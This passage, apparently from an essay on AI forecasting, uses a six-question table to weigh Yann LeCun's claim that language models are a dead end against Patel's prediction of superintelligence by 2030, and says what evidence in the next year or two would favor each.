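The failures and successes since 2015 suggest six questions that apply equally well to skeptical and enthusiastic claims about AI. The table applies them to LeCun's claim that language models are a dead end and Patel's claim that superintelligence will arrive by 2030.

| Question | LeCun | Patel |
|---|---|---|
| What would show that the claim is wrong, and by when? | Perhaps a capable household robot built on a language model, but he gives no date | No such system by the end of 2030 |
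| Which systems does the evidence come from? | Today's robots and driverless cars | The newest models, mostly as AI companies use them |
| What has to stay true for the claim to hold? | Text must remain a poor preparation for physical tasks | Progress in AI research must keep carrying over to other fields |
| Can people check the output before it does harm? | Not in a moving car, which favors his claim | Yes for a training experiment, no for much other work |
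| Who chose the examples? | LeCun, who stresses driving more than mathematics | Patel, who stresses mathematics more than video editing |
| How good is the speaker's record on this kind of claim? | Better on robots than on what language models could learn | Until this fall, he expected a much longer wait |

Patel has made the riskier claim, and LeCun's is closer to what machines can do today. They disagree most on the third question, and the next year or two should provide some evidence on it. That evidence will favor Patel if models start meeting Epoch's standards for open-ended work and robots fold laundry as fast as Erdil expects, and LeCun if models keep proving famous theorems while the video editor and the laundry remain out of reach.
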